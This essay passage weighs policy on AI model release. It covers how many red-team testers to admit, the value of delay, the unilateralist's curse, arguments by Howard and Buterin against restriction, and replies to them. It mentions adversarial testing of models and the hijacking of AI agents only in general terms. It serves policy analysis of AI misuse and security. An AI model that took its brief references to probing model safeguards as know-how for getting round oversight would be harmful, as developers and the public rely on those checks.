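The number of testers worth admitting depends on the form of access, as two changes to the assumptions show. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies. If only a tenth of the benefit then survives, perhaps because the findings improve the next model, the 69th tester is the last worth admitting. If private testing instead cuts the harm per person to 0.001, for example because testers see scores but not dangerous answers, the last worth admitting is the 297th.

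| Arrangement | People admitted | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that the developer can repair | 183 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 17.7 |
| Downloaded copies that nobody can repair | 69 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Private testing | 297 | 19.95 | 0.3 | 19.7 |
| Access for 10,000 people, with every fault repaired | 10,000 | 20 | 100 | −80 |

Releasing the model to 10,000 people causes 100 units of harm and prevents at most 20, since there are only 20 faults to find. The harm keeps growing with each additional person, but further testing has no benefit once all the faults are found.

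The exact number of testers admitted matters less than whether the developer can repair the model and how much harm each tester can do. Admitting 500 people to the hosted model would still leave a net benefit of 15 units. A developer may therefore gain more from improving how people test than from deciding whether to admit 150 or 250 of them.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats testers as independent and all faults as equally hard to find. In practice, many testers try the same tricks, so their findings overlap. Faults also differ in difficulty. If each tester has a 0.039 chance of finding each of ten easy faults and a 0.001 chance of finding each of ten hard ones, the average is still 0.02, but it is now worth admitting only 143 testers, and almost nine of the ten hard faults remain. More testers of the same kind would not help much, but a few people with unusual skills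 might, as Gray Swan's contests suggest.

The harm per tester also varies. A sensible developer admits the people it trusts most first, so later testers are probably riskier. If testers can download the model, a single leak can make it available to everyone, and the harm then no longer depends on how many people the developer approved.

A few catastrophes may also account for most of the expected harm. An average of 0.01 units of harm per person could mean a 1% chance that each person does 1 unit, or a one-in-a-million chance that each does 10,000. The calculation gives the same result for both, but a developer could estimate the first chance from experience and would have to guess the second. Nobody can measure such small probabilities accurately enough to rule out a true chance of one in 100,000, which would raise the harm per person to 0.1 and lower the cut-off from 183 to 69.

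The calculation's largest omission is the benefit people get from uses other than testing. Glasswing's partners, for example, used Mythos Preview mainly to repair their own software. If each of the 10,000 people gained 0.02 units from ordinary lawful use, wide release would add 200 units of benefit and the result would change from −80 to +120. Someone who favours open release can therefore accept every number in the table and still reject its conclusion, but they would need to show that most of the lawful benefits require the weights and not just hosted access.

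### Waiting before an irreversible release

A developer cannot take back a model after publishing it, so waiting to publish is valuable if the developer can learn something in the meantime.

Publishing the flaw-finding model now could do more good than harm on average and still be worse than waiting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that publishing would do 10 units of good, because defenders would benefit most, and a 30% chance that it would do 20 units of harm. Publishing now would then do 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit of good on average. Suppose also that six months of restricted use would show which case is true, but the delay would reduce the good from a safe release by 2 units. The developer would then publish only in the good case, so waiting would do 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units of good on average.

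Waiting is worthwhile here only because it settles the question. If the developer learned nothing in those six months, it would face the same uncertainty with less to gain, and publishing would be worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4. A pause should therefore come with a plan for what to measure, such as how quickly maintainers install repairs, and a date for deciding. Otherwise a company can call any refusal to share its model a temporary precaution.

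### When many developers can release

Waiting also achieves less if another developer publishes a similar model first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases where any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, some will overestimate the benefits. Only one of them has to act, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

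In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate equals V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly expects a harmful action to do good is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose publishing the flaw-finding model has a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly publish it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

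Real developers read many of the same test results, so their errors are not independent, and the chance of a bad release grows more slowly than this. But companies also publish models to win customers or weaken competitors, which makes a bad release more likely than the formula suggests. Özcan and colleagues describe a case close to the curse. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might be able to help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek let anyone download an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

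Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. They could share their evidence, vote, or each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. With five developers and the same errors as before, a majority would wrongly favour publication 3% of the time, whereas if each decided alone, at least one would publish 58% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety guidelines.

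One objection is that such a rule would also have stopped people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them presumably disagreed with his decision. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that a vote could include everyone the decision affects, which might have favoured Ellsberg. Such a vote would also be a fairer way to decide about AI models, but it is hard to organise when developers are in rival countries.

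The same problem occurs in reverse when any one of several people can block an action, such as a test that needs unanimous approval, because the most pessimistic person then decides whether it goes ahead.

### The case against restriction

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a proposal to license the most advanced models, Howard (2023) rejects the assumption made so far that the developer can be trusted with the model. Howard argues that a general-purpose model can no more be made harmless than a computer or a pen, so the only way to guarantee that the public won't misuse it is to withhold it and offer a narrow service instead. Those who control the full model can then do far more than everyone else, including using it to build the next one faster.

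This gap becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful. Rich companies and governments can train their own models, and criminals can get one through bribery, blackmail or theft. Restricting access would therefore mostly exclude people who can't afford to train a model and aren't willing to steal one. Howard thinks most people would use a powerful model to create or protect, so society is safer if experts everywhere can use it to find and counter threats.

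Howard also expects restrictions to fail without extreme surveillance. People can pool their home computers to train models, so a government enforcing limits would have to police what citizens do on their own machines. Licensing might be impossible to undo, since the licensed companies would gain the power and the motive to defend it. The argument from irreversibility applies to regulation as well as to release. Howard would regulate use instead. People who cause harm would be liable for it, operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

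In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, adds that central authorities often cause the dangers they are supposed to prevent. One example is the possibility that government-funded research started the Covid pandemic. Buterin also thinks that armed forces are most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that safety laws normally exempt them. If the flaw-finding model were withheld from the public, an army could still use it to attack another country's power grid.

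Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include better software security and vaccines that any well-equipped hospital could make. But he also criticises decentralised AI enthusiasts who pay too little attention to defence. If attacking is easier than defending, spreading power widely leads to constant danger, or to a strongman who offers protection and never gives up control.

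Buterin even accepts some central restraint in an emergency. If liability were not enough, large-scale AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permission. The signatures would apply to all such chips at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. The aim would be to cut the world's AI computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

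The third part of the case concerns secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace how computer security adopted this idea. They concede that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder, but argue that people who rely on secrecy tend to overlook flaws that outsiders would have found. Organisations published supposedly anonymous records, such as Netflix viewing histories, despite experts' doubts, and became more careful only after researchers showed they could identify people in the records.

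Hall and colleagues compare the risk of misuse with that of encrypted messaging. Criminals use encrypted messaging, but so do dissidents and journalists, and security researchers overwhelmingly support developing it. Hall and colleagues do not claim that this settles the question for AI, and say the answer depends on the context.

### How defenders of restriction reply

The worry about concentrated power is well founded. The US government's restrictions on Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, left foreigners dependent on a government they could not vote for. But open weights only partly solve this problem. The companies that train the best models can keep their next one private, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will make the market for AI chips less concentrated. Someone with the weights but no data centre can't use the model on the same scale as a large company. Long's jointly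 owned models would spread control further, but the people with the most computing power would still have the most influence.

Howard's prediction about home computers has not come true so far, since decentralised training remains far behind the frontier. A company can also keep its own weights private without anyone monitoring what people do at home. Restriction fails mostly because other companies choose to publish models that are only months behind. That supports agreements between developers and governments, and does not show that all control is hopeless.

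Liability is useful against a company that sells a carelessly made product, but much weaker against an anonymous attacker in another country. Buterin acknowledges that some users will be too poor to pay or impossible to identify, and suggests also making the owners of hacked equipment liable. This would encourage owners to repair their software, which was the Glasswing partners' bottleneck, but it would also punish a small hospital for an attack it lacked the staff to prevent.

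The comparison with computer security supports wider testing more than it supports publishing weights. Kerckhoffs was concerned with attacks on the secret system itself. The comparison works well when outsiders find a way to hijack an AI agent, because its developer can use their report to protect it. But someone who uses a flaw-finding model to break into a hospital is attacking the hospital's software rather than the model, and studying the model more closely won't repair that software. Hall and colleagues themselves favour graded disclosure, in which the developer hears about a flaw before the public does. Anthropic's restricted programme is closer to that than an immediate release would be.

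Kerckhoffs also allowed one secret, the key. A developer could likewise publish its model's design, training data and test results but keep the weights secret. However, weights make a poor key, because a stolen copy keeps working even if the developer changes the original. Anyone who relies on keeping weights secret needs excellent security and a plan for when it fails.

### Which facts and values are in dispute

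Some of this disagreement is about facts. Howard expects that many defenders with a powerful model would protect society better than a few, whereas supporters of restriction expect attackers to use it faster than defenders can repair their systems. Researchers could test this by comparing how long serious flaws stay unpatched before and after a capable open model appears. They could also measure, at least roughly, two other points of dispute: how long restriction can delay the spread of a capability, and whether outsiders can get enough access without the weights.

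It is much harder to estimate how likely a company or government is to abuse exclusive control of a powerful model. Past monopolies and arms races offer some guidance, but none involved a technology that can do skilled work by itself. The probability that a published model will cause a catastrophe is equally uncertain. People tend to be confident about one of these dangers and sceptical about the other, although the evidence for both is limited.

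People who agreed on every probability might still disagree about values. One person may accept a small chance of disaster to avoid a lasting concentration of power, while another would accept less freedom to avoid the disaster. Howard treats access to powerful tools much like education or the vote, as something people should have unless they do harm with it. Özcan and colleagues would require a developer to show that release is safe, because nobody can recall a released model and waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

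Whether a company publishes or withholds a model, it does so without the consent of everyone affected. Withholding the model restricts what other people can use, and publishing it exposes them to risks. Someone who objects to private companies imposing that restriction has the same reason to object when they impose those risks.
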